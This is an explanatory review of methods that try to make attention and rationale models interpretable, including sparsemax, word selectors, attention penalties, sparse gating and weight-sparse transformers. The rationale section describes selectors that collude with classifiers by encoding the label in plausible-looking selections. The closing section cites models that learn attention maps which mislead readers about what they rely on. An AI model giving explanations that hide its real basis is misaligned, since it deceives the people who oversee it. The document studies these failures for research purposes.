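In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the zeros help when the vectors are already mixed. They trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers on three of Jain and Wallace's classification tasks, using either softmax or sparsemax to combine the encoder's vectors. They compared the attention weights with the importance of the input words and, separately, of the internal vectors at the same positions. The table gives the average rank correlation (τ) for importance measured with gradients.

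| Model | Words: IMDB | Words: 20 Newsgroups | Words: SST | Vectors: IMDB | Vectors: 20 Newsgroups | Vectors: SST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

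In the BiLSTM, sparse attention ranked the internal vectors by importance almost perfectly. Some of that agreement is guaranteed, because a vector with a weight of zero adds nothing to the average and so ranks last in both attention and importance. For the input words, however, sparsemax clearly improved the BiLSTM's correlation between attention and importance on only one task, and it lowered the transformer's on all three. When Meister and colleagues gradually increased the sparsity on IMDB, the correlation with word importance tended to fall.

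Leave-one-out gave similar results for the BiLSTM, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 for vectors under sparsemax. For the transformer, the correlations were only 0.15 to 0.25, so even the claim about vectors is supported only by gradients in that model.

The likely reason is that each vector depends on many words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the influence on a vector was spread across words, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has an equal share). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. So even when a heatmap highlights a single word, the vector at that position can contain information from half the sentence.

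They also suspected that sparse attention leads the encoder to mix more. Their figures give this little support, since the influence was slightly less spread out with sparsemax in five of six comparisons. But another of their experiments shows that an encoder can adapt to the attention layer. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when they changed only the attention of a trained BiLSTM, making it as different as possible from the original, but stayed at 0.90 when they trained a new model to attend differently, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had found with their adversaries.

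Meister and colleagues cite some favorable evidence from Treviso and Martins (2020), who used a different measure and found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

### Selecting words before classifying

If mixing is the problem, one remedy is to apply the zeros to the input, before any mixing takes place. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector picks some of the words, and a classifier receives only those. Training minimizes

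(prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected)

The second term keeps the selection short, and the third favours whole phrases over scattered words. The selector learns without labels showing which words are right. An unselected word can't affect the classifier, whereas a word given zero weight by sparsemax might still do so.

Lei and colleagues tried this on beer reviews, where the model predicts the rating for one aspect of the beer. Annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect in about 1,000 test reviews. The table gives the percentage of selected words that fell in sentences marked as discussing the predicted aspect. Each method selected about the same share of the text.

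| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most attended words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These figures measure agreement with people, so they show that the selections are plausible, but the case for faithfulness rests on the model's design. With only the selected words, the predicted ratings were nearly as accurate as with the full text. On a task of finding similar questions in a technical forum, using 11.6 percent of the words gave a better score (54.6) than using the whole body of the question (53.0).

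This approach can fail because the selector still processes the entire text, so it can make the decision itself and encode it in its selection. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks a comma for one class and a full stop for the other. The classifier would be highly accurate, but the selected punctuation mark would not explain what in the text led to the decision.

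A less obvious code would be much harder to catch. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that imitates an ordinary black-box classifier, then picks the three most positive or most negative words to match its verdict. Its selections would look sensible. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several attempts to prevent such collusion, including an extra predictor that uses only the unselected text. But a selector could include every relevant word and still add a cue, and the classifier might use only the cue.

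Collusion also happens without anyone designing it. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025), it appeared in most cases. By the end of training, the selector typically picked a text's opening sentence for one class and a later sentence for the other.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how stable the selections are. They replaced one word at a time in film-review sentences with a word of similar meaning ("story" with "narrative") and kept the cases where the prediction didn't change. The selection still changed in 34 percent of these cases for the more accurate of their two models and 23 percent for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70 percent of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and tried to match selections to sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. So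 these models show which words the classifier received, but the reason for the prediction may lie in the selector, which nobody has explained.

### Penalizing distant attention

Language models can't easily discard most of their input before processing it, so work on them has put the constraint inside the network. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, divided text into blocks of 2 to 10 tokens, with boundaries where neighbouring tokens have dissimilar embeddings, and added a penalty to the training loss:

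penalty = Σ λ(layer) × (attention weight from i to j) × (distance between the blocks of i and j)

The sum covers all layers, heads and pairs of positions. In the best version, λ rises with the fifth power of depth. It is 0 in the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, 0.02 in the sixth and 1 in the last. Diederich fine-tuned the model on a single book.

| Penalty | Perplexity | Adherence to the blocks |
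| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.57 | 0.119 |
| Rising steeply with depth | 7.87 | 0.194 |
| Equal in every layer | 9.27 | 0.509 |

The cheap version is cheap partly because it changes so little. (Diederich calls the last column "fidelity", but it measures only how far attention keeps to the blocks.)

Diederich asserts that there is "no gap between explanation and mechanism" in such a model, but no experiment removes or alters anything to test this. The claim is doubtful because the early layers can still mix tokens from the whole text, so late-layer attention to a nearby block can pick up information from far away. The paper's worked example is also open to doubt. In a sentence that begins "The neural network detected suspicious activity", the final full stop puts 58.4 percent of its last-layer attention on the first three words, and Diederich concludes that the model bases its decision mainly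 on the subject of the sentence. But the first token is the usual attention sink, so the weight may not show that the model relies on the subject.

### Closing most attention connections

A more drastic method limits attention in every layer. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, gave each pair of positions in each head a gate g that is either 0 or 1:

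output = Σⱼ gⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The query and key set the probability that the gate is open. Further training of an existing model closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near a chosen target. The gated weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can take nothing from any position, much as gated attention can switch a head off.

GPT-2 kept only 0.22 percent of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 has far fewer than one open connection per query on average, so in a typical head most positions attend to nothing.

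Draye and colleagues tested the result by ranking the heads with activation patching, keeping the top ones and freezing the rest. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, while the original needed 61. The 9 heads also had cleaner induction patterns. On other tasks, including the indirect object task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

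This is better evidence than a tidy heatmap. Closing gates throughout the network should also reduce the mixing that undermined sparsemax, although the paper didn't measure that. But the sparse model is a new model, and even with a similar loss it may solve a task differently from the original, so its attention patterns may not explain the original's decisions. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

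### Removing most of the network's parameters

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each parameter matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. They then pruned the models to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

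One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 components and 9 connections:

1. An early feed-forward layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for "this is a quotation mark" and one for whether it is single or double.
2. A later head uses the first signal in its keys, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second signal in its values, so it copies the type of mark to the end, where the model outputs the match.

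Here an attention pattern comes with a full account of why the head attends and what it moves. Without that account, the pattern can reveal very little. In another circuit, which tracks how deeply a list is nested, one head has a query near zero, so it spreads its attention evenly over the text and gets the average number of opening brackets. Its heatmap would be blank, although the nesting count depends on this head.

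Gao and colleagues found that replacing everything outside a circuit with its average activation preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. They don't regard this kind of ablation as a perfect test of faithfulness. The bracket circuit also suggested that the model relies on an average, in which case a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity.

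These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of the same ability, far more than the other methods require, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise lists unstable training and poor scaling as the method's main limitation. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the models' nonzero parameters can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. To apply the method to existing models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model jointly with translators to and from an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark.

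### Vision transformers that output their own maps

Some vision transformers produce an explanation in the same pass as the prediction. Several are trained so that their attention matches maps that people find sensible, which mostly improves plausibility. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, left attention weights out of the explanation. Their model scores the final vector of the CLS token for each class, as usual, and scores the final vector of every patch in the same way. The patch scores are trained to match SHAP maps, which took 500 runs with masked patches per image.

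The researchers trained one model on ImageNet with these maps and one without, then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's. Adding 0.7 times the difference to the parameters of classifiers for ten other datasets gave those classifiers similar maps. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886.

The prediction doesn't pass through the map, so nothing in the design makes the map faithful. Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore tested the maps by masking patches in order of their scores and recording how the model's confidence changed. The maps did at least as well as SHAP in 36 of 40 comparisons and beat random scores in all 40. But when the researchers shuffled the training maps between images, so that each picture had the wrong one, the model still got 96 percent of the improvement in ranking patches, though only 57 percent of the improvement in finding the most important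 one. Much of the ranking thus seems to come from learning where important patches generally lie.

### Checking what a constrained model uses

Models can learn to put little attention on words they still rely on, and Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that the resulting maps misled the people who read them. A network trained under a constraint on its attention weights may satisfy the constraint by moving information around while still depending on the same words, so researchers need to check separately what the model uses.

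Checking whether attention explains the model requires changing words in the input text and rerunning the whole network. With a select-then-classify model, it also helps to train a new classifier on the selected words in scrambled order, or on only their number and positions. If the new classifier can recover the label from number and positions alone, the selection itself encodes the label.
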